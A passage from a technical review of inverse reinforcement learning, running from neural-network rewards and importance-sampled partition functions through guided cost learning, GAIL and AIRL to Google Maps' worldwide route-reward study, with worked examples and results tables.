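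The two models give every observed sequence the same probability, so behavioural data cannot be used to distinguish between them, though it can count against both. If the colleague avoids the High Street for a whole week because of roadworks, her choices are correlated from one evening to the next, and neither model allows for that unless the analyst adds the roadworks to the state. Evidence that favours one explanation over the other has to come from another source, such as asking her why she turned right.

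The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the fitted reward to help the agent. Suppose an adviser persuades the agent in the coin example to take the sure reward every time. If the tosses were mistakes, the average value of the agent's choices rises from 0.73 to 1. If it tossed the coin only when it had some private reason to, the average falls from 1.31 to 1. Both calculations use the same fitted reward and policy.

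## Neural rewards and sampled partition functions, 2011 to 2018

The two passes that fit a maximum-entropy reward go through every state and require knowing where each action leads. This is practical for a road map but not for a robot arm. Dividing an arm's seven joint angles and seven joint speeds into ten levels each gives 10¹⁴ states, compared with just over 300,000 for the Pittsburgh road map, and nobody has a table of what happens when the gripper pushes a plate against a rack. A weighted-sum reward also needs a list of features, and the features of a good movement are hard to name. Between 2011 and 2018, researchers replaced the exact sums with samples and the weighted sum with a neural network. The formula for the likelihood stayed much the same, but they could now only estimate its value, and one of the most successful methods did not return a reward.

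### A network in place of the weighted sum

The change of reward function is the easier of the two. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, feed the features of each state into a neural network and take its output as the reward $r_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the network's parameters. By the chain rule, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

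$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} = \sum_s \big(\mu_D(s) - \mu_\theta(s)\big)\,\frac{\partial r_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\mu_D(s)$ is how often the demonstrations visit state $s$, and $\mu_\theta(s)$ is how often the agent would visit it on average under the model. The term in brackets comes from the same two passes as before. The last term comes from backpropagation, which computes how each parameter of the network affects its output.

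In the example of the colleague at the fork, if the network currently gives a reward of −1 per minute, the model assigns the three roads probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, as before. If she takes the High Street, the errors on the three roads are +0.133, −0.117 and −0.016. Backpropagation turns these errors into an adjustment for every parameter, whatever the network's size. A linear reward is the special case of a network with a single layer.

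The log-likelihood is still concave in the rewards of the individual states, at least when outcomes are deterministic, but it is generally not concave in the parameters of the network. For example, suppose the network multiplies the minutes by $u$ and the result by $v$, so that the reward per minute is $uv$. The settings (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both give −1 per minute and a probability of 0.867 for the High Street. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the reward is zero and the probability is one third. A concave function cannot dip between two equally high points. Gradient ascent that starts at (0, 0) never leaves, because changing $u$ has no effect while $v$ is zero, and vice versa. The two peaks describe the same reward, so it doesn't matter which one we find, but in a larger network different peaks may describe different rewards.

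Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids, with demonstrations in which 30 per cent of the actions were random. The first test used a 32-by-32 grid containing coloured objects. A square had a positive reward if it was within three squares of one colour and within two squares of another, a negative reward if it was near only the first colour, and no reward otherwise. No weighted sum of the two kinds of nearness can express this, because being near the second colour has to raise the reward near the first colour and change nothing elsewhere. The linear method did badly. The network matched an earlier method based on Gaussian processes, which estimate the reward of a state from those of similar states, but it needed more demonstrations.

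The second test was harder. Each square was red or blue at random, and its reward was positive if exactly four of the nine squares in the 3×3 block centred on it were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. Two neighbourhoods that differ in one square can have opposite rewards, so a method that relies on similarity fails. The network did much better than the Gaussian process, including on new maps. With wider filters that cover several squares, it also learned the neighbourhood features from the raw colours when given more demonstrations.

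These results show that maximum-entropy IRL can fit complicated rewards. But the grid in the first test had only 1,024 states. The algorithm was given all the transitions and planned from scratch after every update, and representing the reward with a neural network does not make that planning easier.

### Estimating Z from samples

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already found a way to do without the transition model. They run some policy on the real system, record the paths it produces, and use these paths to estimate what the model would do under a given reward. The technique is importance sampling. Suppose the paths come from a distribution $q$, called the proposal. Then

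$$Z = \sum_\zeta \exp(R(\zeta)) = \mathbb{E}_{\zeta \sim q}\left[\frac{\exp(R(\zeta))}{q(\zeta)}\right] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\exp(R(\zeta_j))}{q(\zeta_j)}$$

where $R(\zeta)$ is the total reward of a path and $M$ is the number of samples. Dividing by $q(\zeta)$ corrects for the fact that some paths turn up more often than others. The same weights give an estimate of the expected features.

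When outcomes are random, the probability of a sampled path is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the system's transition probabilities. The 2008 model of a path contains the same transition probabilities, so they cancel in the ratio, leaving $\exp(R(\zeta))$ divided by the probability of the actions. The experimenter knows that probability because she chose the policy, and running the system produces the transitions, so she doesn't need a model of them. This method keeps the 2008 model's mistake about luck. In the earlier coin example, if a sampler tosses the coin with probability 0.27, weighting its samples again gives the toss a probability of 0.91. The error is small for a robot arm whose movements are nearly deterministic.

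Relative entropy IRL also differs from maximum entropy in its objective, which Osa and colleagues describe as finding the path distribution closest to that of a baseline policy, among those that match the features. The solution multiplies the baseline probability of each path by the exponential of its reward, so the choice of baseline affects the answer. On the three equally good routes of the label-bias example, a baseline that picks at random at every junction brings back the split of 25, 25 and 50 per cent that maximum entropy had removed. The two methods agree when every path has the same number of steps and every step offers the same number of actions. Snoswell and colleagues derive both methods from one framework and used the connection to propose an importance-sampling algorithm for maximum-entropy IRL. In that algorithm, the proposal distribution should affect only the accuracy of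 the estimate.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the estimate of $Z$ is unbiased as long as $q$ gives every path some probability. The estimates then average out to the right answer, but hardly any of them need be close to it. Suppose one of the 1,048,576 ten-step paths in the earlier example has a reward of 0 and all the others have −20. The true $Z$ is 1.002, nearly all of it from the good path. A sample of 1,000 uniform draws misses that path 99.9 per cent of the time, and the estimate is then 0.002, which is about 460 times too small. If the draws hit the path once, the estimate is about 1,049, which is about a thousand times too large.

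The log-likelihood depends on $\log Z$, and the logarithm of an unbiased estimate of $Z$ is a biased estimate of $\log Z$. In this example, the average estimate of $\log Z$ is about −6.1, while the true value is 0.002. An analyst who fits a reward with such an estimate will greatly overestimate the probability of the demonstrated path.

A better proposal makes the estimate much more accurate. If half the draws take the good path and the rest are uniform, 1,000 draws give a typical error of about 3 per cent. The ideal proposal chooses paths in proportion to $\exp(R(\zeta))$. Every weight then equals $Z$, so a single draw would be enough. But that proposal is the maximum-entropy distribution for the current reward, and sampling from it requires solving the planning problem that sampling was meant to avoid. It also changes whenever the reward changes, so no fixed proposal stays good for long.

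Boularias and colleagues reported good policies from a few demonstrations in simulated car racing, gridworlds and a ball-in-a-cup game. Their reward was linear in chosen features, which leaves less room for error than a neural network does. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the next step was to replace the uninformed baseline with a sampler guided by the current reward.

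### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, train the sampler and the reward together. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Run the current policy on the robot and add the new paths to a pool of all the paths so far.
2. Use the pool to estimate $Z$ and improve the network. The update raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of the sampled paths in proportion to their weights.
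3. Improve the policy a little under the new reward, with a bonus for entropy, so that its next samples fall in places that now look good.

In step 2, with weights $\omega_j = \exp(R_\theta(\zeta_j))/q(\zeta_j)$ and $N$ demonstrations, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{demos}} \frac{\partial R_\theta(\zeta_i)}{\partial \theta} - \sum_{j} \frac{\omega_j}{\sum_k \omega_k}\,\frac{\partial R_\theta(\zeta_j)}{\partial \theta}$$

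The gradient is again the observed term minus the expected term, but the expectation is estimated from samples. Guided cost learning updates the reward during a single run of policy training instead of planning afresh for every reward update. Gleave and Toyer point out that the policy need not be optimal for the current reward, because the importance weights correct for the difference. This correction works only if the policy covers the important paths.

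Finn and colleagues took several steps to keep training stable. When the network trained on small batches, they had to include the demonstrations among the sampled paths, because otherwise the objective often grew without limit. If no sample resembles a demonstration, the network can keep raising the demonstration's reward without a matching rise in the estimated $Z$. They also limited how far the policy could move in one step, and they penalised rewards that changed abruptly along a path or failed to improve as a demonstration went on. The last penalty suits tasks that end in reaching a target, but would be wrong for a task that involves going back.

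In a test on a simulated moving point, where the true distribution of paths was known, the policy learned with both the entropy bonus and the weights came close to that distribution in its average and spread. Without the bonus, the policy had roughly the right average path but no variation around it, and without the weights it varied too much.

The main experiments used a PR2, a research robot with seven joints in its arm. The robot had to place a plate gently into a slot in a dish rack and, in a separate task, pour almonds from one cup into another, which it could locate only through its camera. People demonstrated both tasks by moving the arm by hand, 20 times for the plate and 30 times for the almonds, according to the paper's appendix. A hand-written cost function for the plate task led to a fast, rough movement that cracked a plate. The success rate for the almond task is the share of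 15 almonds that ended up in the target cup, averaged over two cup positions.

| Task and type of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, policy trained alongside the cost | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Almonds, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Almonds, no hidden layers | 0% | 0% | not reported |

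Both methods used a similar number of robot runs to learn the cost (about 100 for the plate and up to 150 for the almonds), so the comparison supports the idea that the samples need to follow the reward. In simulation, too, giving the older methods more samples generally didn't help, since the extra samples came from the same unsuitable distribution. The bottom row suggests that the pouring task needed a network. But the robot was tested on very few target positions, and the test slot for the plate lay among the nine slots in the demonstrations.

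The policy trained alongside the cost function poured almonds successfully 84.7 per cent of the time, but a new policy trained on the finished function succeeded only 34 per cent of the time. This difference matters most to anyone who wants the reward itself. Finn and colleagues explain that the learned costs tend to fit the demonstrations only locally, near the paths the sampler visited. They suggest that one can still learn a task by keeping the policy and discarding the cost. That may be acceptable to a robotics engineer, but it would tell an observer little about what the demonstrator was trying to do.

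### A reward inside a discriminator

Guided cost learning alternates between updating a reward to separate demonstrations from samples and updating a policy so that its samples score well under that reward. Generative adversarial networks, which researchers were using to produce realistic images, have a similar structure. They train two networks against each other: a generator that produces samples and a discriminator that estimates the probability that a given sample is real. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) proved in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* that the two methods are equivalent for a certain form of discriminator.

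If demonstrated paths have density $p$ and the policy's paths have density $q$, the best possible discriminator gives a path the probability $p/(p+q)$ of being a demonstration. We know $q$, because it is our own policy. So the discriminator needs to learn only $p$, and we can give $p$ the maximum-entropy form:

$$D(\zeta) = \frac{\exp(R_\theta(\zeta))/Z}{\exp(R_\theta(\zeta))/Z + q(\zeta)}, \qquad \log\frac{D(\zeta)}{1 - D(\zeta)} = R_\theta(\zeta) - \log Z - \log q(\zeta)$$

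Training it is ordinary logistic regression, with $\log Z$ as one more number to fit. The discriminator maximises the average of $\log D$ on demonstrations plus the average of $\log(1-D)$ on the policy's samples. The derivative of $\log D$ with respect to the reward is $1 - D$, and that of $\log(1-D)$ is $-D$. Collecting terms gives the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_p\left[\frac{\partial R_\theta}{\partial \theta}\right] - \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[2D\,\frac{\partial R_\theta}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

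where $\mu$ is an equal mixture of demonstrations and samples. The factor $2D$ is the model's density for the path divided by its estimate of the mixture's density, which is the importance weight for a sample from $\mu$. Guided cost learning draws on the same mixture once it adds the demonstrations to its pool. So the discriminator's gradient is the sampled maximum-entropy gradient, and the value of $Z$ that suits the discriminator best is the importance-sampling estimate. The policy, for its part, tries to raise the average of $\log D - \log(1-D)$. By the formula above, this is its expected reward plus its entropy, minus a constant.

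Suppose that at the fork the colleague takes the High Street on 60 per cent of evenings, the ring road on 30 per cent and the river road on 10 per cent, and the policy starts by choosing at random. The best discriminator gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.47 and 0.23 that a trip on each road is hers. Adding $\log q$ to the log-odds gives rewards of −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, up to a constant. Once the policy has learned to drive as she does, the two drivers are indistinguishable and the best discriminator gives 0.5 for every road. The log-odds are then all zero, but the formula keeps the reward separate from the policy, so adding the new $\log q$ still gives the same three rewards.

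Someone who can compute $q$ could also fit the policy to the demonstrations directly, a method called behavioural cloning. Finn, Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for learning a reward first. First, a cloned policy that makes a small mistake may end up somewhere the demonstrations never went, where it makes a larger one. Second, a cloned policy that is too simple to represent all the demonstrations spreads its probability over them and the space between them. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, such a policy may drive into the obstacle, whereas a policy trained on a learned reward tends to settle on one side.

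### Imitation without a reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, reached a similar algorithm starting from a different question. Many people who use IRL ultimately want a policy, so Ho and Ermon asked why one should have to learn a reward first. Their method, GAIL, skips that step.

Ho and Ermon's argument extends the feature matching of Abbeel and Ng. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. If the reward can take any value for each state and action, every state–action pair has its own feature, so matching the features means matching the whole occupancy measure. Ho and Ermon proved that running maximum causal entropy IRL with no penalty on the reward, then finding the best policy for the learned reward, gives a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. The rewards are only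 the Lagrange multipliers for the matching constraints, so one could look for the matching policy directly.

Matching the demonstrator's occupancy measure exactly is a bad idea with limited data, because the learner would have to avoid every state and action missing from the demonstrations. A penalty on the reward relaxes this requirement, and each choice of penalty corresponds to a different way of measuring the mismatch between the learner's and demonstrator's occupancy measures. Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that leads to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which a discriminator can estimate. GAIL therefore alternates between training an ordinary discriminator on single state–action pairs and improving the policy with the discriminator's output as a temporary reward. Each policy update is small because the estimates are noisy.

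They tested GAIL on nine simulated control problems, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure walk. On the harder ones it nearly always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance, and on the humanoid it equalled the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried. Behavioural cloning never got above 60 per cent on the humanoid. Matching a fixed set of features linearly did worse than random actions on a four-legged "ant". Cloning did better than GAIL on one task, in which an arm reaches for a target.

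GAIL needs few demonstrations but many simulated steps, about as many as it took to train the expert on the true reward. It still does the reinforcement learning that earlier methods did in their inner loop, but alternates policy updates with discriminator updates. Some later methods avoid this alternation. Ho and Ermon also set the weight on the entropy term to zero in eight of the nine problems, so the maximum-entropy principle, which selected a single distribution in the 2008 method, contributed little to the results.

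GAIL imitates behaviour without explaining it. Its discriminator has no separate term for the policy's density, so after successful training it outputs 0.5 everywhere and gives no information about what the expert wanted. If the High Street closes, a policy that imitates the colleague has no basis for choosing another road.

### Rewards for a changed environment

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep GAIL's performance and recover a reward as well. Their method is called AIRL. They first built the discriminator over whole paths that Finn, Christiano and colleagues had proposed but not tested, and found that it learned poorly, because it easily overfitted and its signal to the policy was noisy. AIRL uses single steps instead:

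$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp(f(s,a))}{\exp(f(s,a)) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

When the policy matches the expert, $D$ is one half, so $f(s,a)$ equals $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$, the log of the expert's action probability. In a soft model, this log probability is the advantage, the action's value minus the state's value. For the colleague driving home with beta at 1, the advantages of left, right and straight on are −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14.

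The advantage is a valid reward, since maximising it with an entropy bonus reproduces the driver's behaviour, but it goes wrong when the roads change. Suppose roadworks add ten minutes to the High Street. A driver who wants to save time would switch to the ring road. An agent that maximises the advantage keeps turning left into the queue, because the advantage scores the turn using the old travel times and doesn't penalise the minutes that follow.

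To separate the two, Fu and colleagues split $f$ into a reward and a correction:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The terms in $h$ are potential-based shaping, so they don't change the optimal policy. $h$ is meant to absorb the values of the states, including travel times, and leave the true reward in $g$. Fu et al. proved that this happens, up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, outcomes are deterministic, and the states are sufficiently connected. Later theoretical work examines further how far AIRL can recover a reward. AIRL is exactly equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL only when the policy is already optimal for the current $f$. Before that, the training signal weights each state by how often the current policy visits it, which may be far from how often the optimal policy for $f$ would.

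On small random problems with 16 states, $g$ recovered the true reward. A version of the method that let the reward depend on the action learned the advantage instead, and it did little better than acting at random when the transitions changed.

Fu and colleagues then tried two larger problems in which the environment changed after training. In a maze, the opening in a wall moved from the left side to the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal, while the other methods headed for the old opening. They also trained on a four-legged ant that ran forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With a new policy trained on the state-only reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its back legs, scoring 130.3. The policy GAIL had learned before the change scored −58.8, and training on the true reward gave 315.5.

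Two later papers repeated these tests as a baseline for their own methods. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reported 175.5 on the ant for the state-only reward and 46.1 when the reward could depend on the action. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reported 111.7 with the state-only reward and 298.1 with a variant that gives each state a learned weight. The scores vary considerably between implementations, but the state-only reward keeps its advantage over the action-dependent one.

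That advantage has a price when nothing changes. The next table gives average scores on ordinary imitation tasks, each with 50 demonstrations.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator over whole paths | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL, reward on states and actions | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
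| AIRL, reward on states only | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

With an unrestricted reward, AIRL imitates about as well as GAIL, so learning a reward need not make imitation worse. The state-only reward does nearly as well on two of the tasks but gets only about half the expert's score on the half-cheetah, a two-legged running figure. A state-only reward cannot penalize effort, for instance, so a user has to decide in advance whether the expert cares about such things.

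Even the maze result did not hold up when *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (2018) trained AIRL in two other mazes and then mirrored them. AIRL's reward had overfitted to the original maze and did not transfer. Limiting how much information the discriminator could use gave a smoother reward, which transferred more reliably. A discriminator learns only from places that the expert or the policy has visited, and a flexible network can assign almost any reward to the unvisited places, which the agent has to cross in a mirrored maze.

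## Exact planning on a worldwide road network, 2023

On a road network, unlike with a robot arm, the outcome of every turn is known, so the only obstacle to exact planning is size. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) kept exact planning and fitted rewards to roads worldwide. Their MDP has about 200 million states, more than 600 times as many as the Pittsburgh taxi study. They trained on 110 million routes and validated on 10 million. Training the final model took 1.4 GPU-years (1.4 years on a single graphics processor).

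The routes came from people who navigated with Google Maps during a two-week period, with identifying details removed. The researchers discarded trips that contained loops, had poor GPS data or were unusually long. The average car trip covered 9.7 km and about 100 road segments in 13 minutes. A second, smaller dataset covered two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters.

### A reward for every road segment

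The study compared three kinds of reward function. The first is a weighted sum of features such as predicted travel time, distance, surface and speed limit, with 3,900 weights worldwide. The second passes the features through a small neural network, with 144,000 parameters in total. The third gives each connection in the road graph its own parameter, 360 million in total. The richest model adds the second and third. All of them start from Google's existing hand-tuned formula, which combines travel time with penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

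The 110 million trips, of about 100 segments each, provide an average of about 30 observations per connection, and presumably far fewer on quiet roads. The researchers therefore penalised the absolute size of the separate parameters, which keeps each one at zero unless the trips provide enough evidence for another value.

The largest of these parameters often corrected errors in the map. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private because it had a gate, so the hand-tuned costs sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. But the gate was almost never closed and people drove through it, so the model added a large positive reward to that segment. In Spokane, the map showed a road as drivable where flexible posts blocked the way, and the model added a large negative reward. These corrections improve the suggested routes, but they are not evidence of how drivers feel about gates, so the model's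 360 million reward parameters can't all be read as preferences.

### One reward for all destinations

Fitting a policy instead of a reward would have required far more parameters. A policy needs different turn probabilities for each destination, whereas only the stopping place changes in the reward. With $S$ states and $A$ actions per state, a table of rewards has on the order of $SA$ entries. A table of policies for every destination has on the order of $S^2A$, because any state might be the destination. With 360 million connections and 200 million destinations, the policy table would have about $7 \times 10^{16}$ entries. Methods that learn action values instead of rewards, such as IQ-Learn, have the same problem. A neural network could compress the table of policies or action values, but it would still have to represent how the best turn depends on the destination.

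The shared reward also makes the finished system fast. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, explains that Google computes the reward of every segment in advance and stores it. When someone asks for directions, an ordinary graph search finds the route with the highest total reward, and no neural network has to run. Google Maps uses the softmax only in training and doesn't sample routes from it, so the choice of likelihood affects users only through the reward it produces.

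This arrangement assumes that drivers value a road the same way wherever they are going. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, which used taxi data from Shanghai, instead lets the reward depend on the destination, partly because drivers' preferences may change near the end of a trip. This is more flexible, but a single stored table of rewards would no longer work for every request.

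Sharing the reward doesn't remove the backward passes needed in training, however, and most of the study is about making them cheaper.

### Regions, compression and a better starting point

The first step was to divide the world into regions and train a separate reward model for each, in parallel. Each trip belongs to exactly one region. Training has to consider all reasonable routes between the start and end of a trip, so Barnes puts the minimum region size at a metropolitan area. Models did worse when tested outside their own region, which suggests that preferences (or the quirks of the map data) vary from place to place. Accuracy was about the same in small and large regions.

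The second step was to compress the graph. The planner stores the exits from each state in a table with a fixed number of slots per state, so a single junction with many exits adds empty slots for every other state. Barnes and colleagues split such junctions. A junction with five exits can become two states with three exits each. The first has two of the original exits and a link with zero reward to the second, which has the other three. They also merged each state with only one exit into the next state, since the driver has no choice to make there.

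| Compression | States | Slots per state | Training steps per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 124,402 | 4.9 | 0.373 | 45.4% |
| Split | 125,278 | 3.0 | 0.412 | 45.5% |
| Merge | 84,069 | 4.9 | 0.843 | 45.5% |
| Both | 84,944 | 3.0 | 0.993 | 45.5% |

Together the two changes made training 2.7 times faster, mostly because of the merging. Merging adds up the features of the combined segments. This is exact for a linear reward but approximate for a neural network, whose output for a sum of features need not equal the sum of its outputs for each segment. The paper calls splitting lossless, which is true of the soft recursion because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials can be computed in stages. Under a softmax over $Q^*$, an extra decision point would change the probabilities, as in the label-bias example, unless the planner treats the two points as one. In any case, the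 measured effect on accuracy was negligible.

The third step was to start the soft recursion in a better place. When $Z$ starts at zero everywhere except the destination, a state 500 steps away keeps a $Z$ of zero until the 500th pass. Barnes and colleagues start instead from the reward of the best path, which Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm finds quickly. Writing $R(\zeta)$ for the total reward of a path $\zeta$ from $s$ to the destination, we have, for any state other than the destination,

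$$0 \;\le\; \max_{\zeta} e^{R(\zeta)} \;\le\; \sum_{\zeta} e^{R(\zeta)} = Z_s$$

The old starting point is on the left, the new one is in the middle and the answer is on the right. For the colleague going home from the fork, the best route has a reward of −6 and the soft value is −5.86, so the new starting point is already close to the answer before the first pass. Barnes and colleagues call this version MaxEnt++, and it trained 16 per cent faster than the original with no loss of accuracy.

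### Soft planning for the first few turns

If the shortest-path values are already close, the planner might not need to run the soft recursion to the end. This is the idea behind Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), the study's main algorithm. It applies the soft recursion a fixed number of times, $H$, called the horizon. For each demonstration, it works as follows:

1. Use Dijkstra's algorithm to find $V^{(0)}(s)$, the reward of the best path from each state to the destination.
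2. For $h = 1, \dots, H$, compute
$$Q^{(h)}(s,a) = r(s,a) + V^{(h-1)}(s'), \qquad V^{(h)}(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q^{(h)}(s,a)$$
3. Turn $Q^{(H)}$ into action probabilities with a softmax.
4. From each state on the demonstrated path, follow these probabilities for $H$ steps and then take the best path to the destination. This gives the expected use of every road.
5. Do the same from the point just after each observed action, with one fewer soft step, and include the road the driver took. The difference between the two gives the gradient.

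The last step compares what followed from the driver's action with what the model predicted before it, as Neu and Szepesvári did in 2007.

When $H$ is 1, $Q^{(1)}$ is the reward of an action followed by the best path, which is $Q^*$. The model is then the softmax over $Q^*$ from goal inference and Bayesian IRL. As $H$ goes to infinity, the recursion converges and the model becomes MaxEnt IRL. The two likelihoods are therefore the ends of one scale, and $H$ is the number of steps over which the driver allows for alternatives. (When $H$ is 0, the driver always takes the best path, which gives maximum margin planning once the margin is included in the reward.)

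Of the three equal routes, routes 1 and 2 share a road before dividing, and route 3 is separate. With a horizon of 1, the shared road is valued no higher than route 3, so each gets probability one half. With a horizon of 2, the recursion reaches the point where the shared road divides and counts both continuations. The shared road then gets two thirds and each route gets one third, as under full maximum entropy. A horizon of $H$ removes label bias only from forks within the next $H$ steps.

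The result is different in the long corridor. With a step cost of 1 and a horizon of 10, an agent at least ten squares from goal A steps towards it with probability 0.881, the same as under the softmax over $Q^*$, because the next few steps offer equally many detours in both directions. One square from the goal, the probability is 0.839, the same as under maximum entropy. The hybrid can agree with goal inference in one part of an environment and with MaxEnt IRL in another.

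### What improved the routes

The researchers compared the methods in nine metropolitan areas, from Cairo to Syracuse, because worldwide training took too much computation to repeat for each method. They counted a prediction as correct only if the highest-reward route matched the driver's route exactly. The hand-tuned costs gave correct predictions for 42.74 per cent of car trips, and the fastest route was correct for 40.34 per cent.

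| Model of the driver | Cars: linear | Cars: separate parameters | Cars: network | Cars: network and separate parameters | Two-wheelers: network and separate parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 42.44% | 48.53% | 42.41% | 46.82% | 52.20% |
| Softmax over $Q^*$ | 45.24% | 49.00% | 46.17% | 49.88% | 55.46% |
| MaxEnt IRL | 45.21% | 49.22% | 45.44% | 50.07% | 54.90% |
| RHIP | 45.52% | 49.26% | 46.26% | 50.30% | 55.64% |

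Accuracy depends much more on the reward function than on the likelihood. Moving from the linear reward to the richest one raised MaxEnt IRL's accuracy on car trips by 4.86 percentage points, from 45.21 to 50.07 per cent. Replacing the softmax over $Q^*$ with MaxEnt IRL raised accuracy by only 0.19 points with the richest reward, and lowered it slightly with the linear one. Even maximum margin planning, which has no model of noise, was more accurate using a reward with a parameter for every connection than MaxEnt IRL was using a linear reward.

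RHIP had the highest accuracy in every column, but its lead was small. With the richest reward, it beat the next-best method by 0.23 points on car trips ($p = 0.051$) and 0.18 points on two-wheelers ($p = 0.122$). Neither difference meets the usual significance threshold of 0.05, but Barnes and colleagues call both statistically significant, using a threshold of 0.122 that appears to have been set to include them. They argue that their test is conservative, since all the methods predicted the same trips. But RHIP had a horizon to tune, and they describe no third set of trips for checking the tuned models. On a second measure, the overlap between predicted and actual routes, RHIP's lead was not significant.

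I applied the same test to the two older likelihoods. On car trips, MaxEnt IRL leads the softmax over $Q^*$, with a $p$-value of about 0.11 by my calculation. On two-wheelers, the softmax over $Q^*$ leads by 0.56 points, with a $p$-value below 0.00001. The clearer difference in this column of rewards therefore favours the softmax over $Q^*$, which is the older method.

MaxEnt IRL also did not have the large lead in the probabilities of observed routes that it had in Pittsburgh. With Google's linear reward, the average log probability of a car trip was −3.93 for the softmax over $Q^*$ and −4.44 for MaxEnt IRL, so the softmax made a typical trip about 1.7 times as probable. With the richest reward, MaxEnt IRL was slightly ahead on car trips (−2.89 against −2.97) and behind on two-wheeler trips (−2.92 against −2.69). The two studies differ in many ways, but this result makes it more likely that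 the restricted class of paths in the Pittsburgh study contributed to the gap there.

A horizon of 10 gave the best accuracy and made training 70 per cent faster than with MaxEnt IRL. The speed is the stronger reason to use it. Barnes and colleagues suggest that the accuracy might come from a better model of people, who may weigh all nearby options and approximate beyond them, but a difference of 0.23 points is weak evidence for a theory of human planning. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea by letting the planning depth vary with the situation. They had 52 people cross a simulated road and used data from 47 people in a simulated driving task. On withheld episodes, their model's top prediction was right 64.7 per cent of the time for pedestrians and 71.8 per cent for drivers, compared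 with 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for ordinary AIRL. But their model also fits the mixture of depths directly to people's actions, which may account for some of the gain.

### The worldwide result

For the worldwide model, the researchers used RHIP with the richest reward. It matched 49.58 per cent of car trips exactly, compared with 42.83 per cent for the hand-tuned penalties, which the paper reports as a 15.9 per cent improvement. The gain for two-wheelers was 24.1 per cent, though there was no worldwide two-wheeler data and the results table covers only the nine metropolitan areas. Part of that gain reflects a weak baseline, since the hand-tuned penalties matched slightly fewer two-wheeler routes than travel time alone. The version of the study that Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, gives figures for individual places, from 3 per cent in Sydney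 to 43 per cent in Kyoto.

These are large gains for a mature product, but they measure agreement with the routes of people who already used Google's navigation. If the colleague turns right because her phone told her to, her turn is evidence about Google's old costs as well as her own preferences. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* makes this objection, adding that the evaluation is proprietary and that the routes of a platform's users may not reflect the preferences of the wider population. Barnes reports that the model also did well in live experiments with users but gives no figures. The data cannot be released for privacy reasons, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

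The system is also better at choosing a route than at assigning probabilities to routes. In the nine metropolitan areas, the reward with only separate parameters matched 49.26 per cent of car trips under RHIP, but the average log probability of a trip was −26.7, compared with −2.88 for the richest reward. The worldwide model's average was −8.19. Google needs only the best route, so inaccurate probabilities do little harm there, but anyone using such a reward to infer a driver's destination would need them to be accurate.

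### When the sum diverges

MaxEnt IRL sometimes failed in training. When rewards came close to zero, the recursion stopped converging and the loss jumped. This is the same divergence as in the corridor, and Barnes and colleagues give the exact condition for it in a general network.

Let $B$ be a matrix with a row and a column for every state except the destination. Its entry for states $i$ and $j$ is $e^{r_{ij}}$ if a road leads from $i$ to $j$, and zero otherwise. Multiplying by $B$ extends every path by one step, so in the long run each step multiplies the total weight of the paths that have not reached the destination by $B$'s largest eigenvalue, $\lambda$. The partition function is finite when $\lambda$ is below 1 and infinite when it is above 1. (The paper's main text reverses these conditions, but its proof is clear.) In a long corridor with a step cost of $c$, $\lambda$ is close to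 $2e^{-c}$, which is below 1 when $c$ exceeds $\ln 2$.

Finding $\lambda$ for a large network takes a lot of computation, but $\lambda$ can't exceed the largest row sum of $B$, which is easy to compute. So $Z$ is finite if the exponentiated rewards of the exits from each state add up to less than 1. At a junction with three exits of equal reward, each reward must be below $-\ln 3$, or about $-1.10$, to pass this check. A network can fail the check and still have a finite $Z$.

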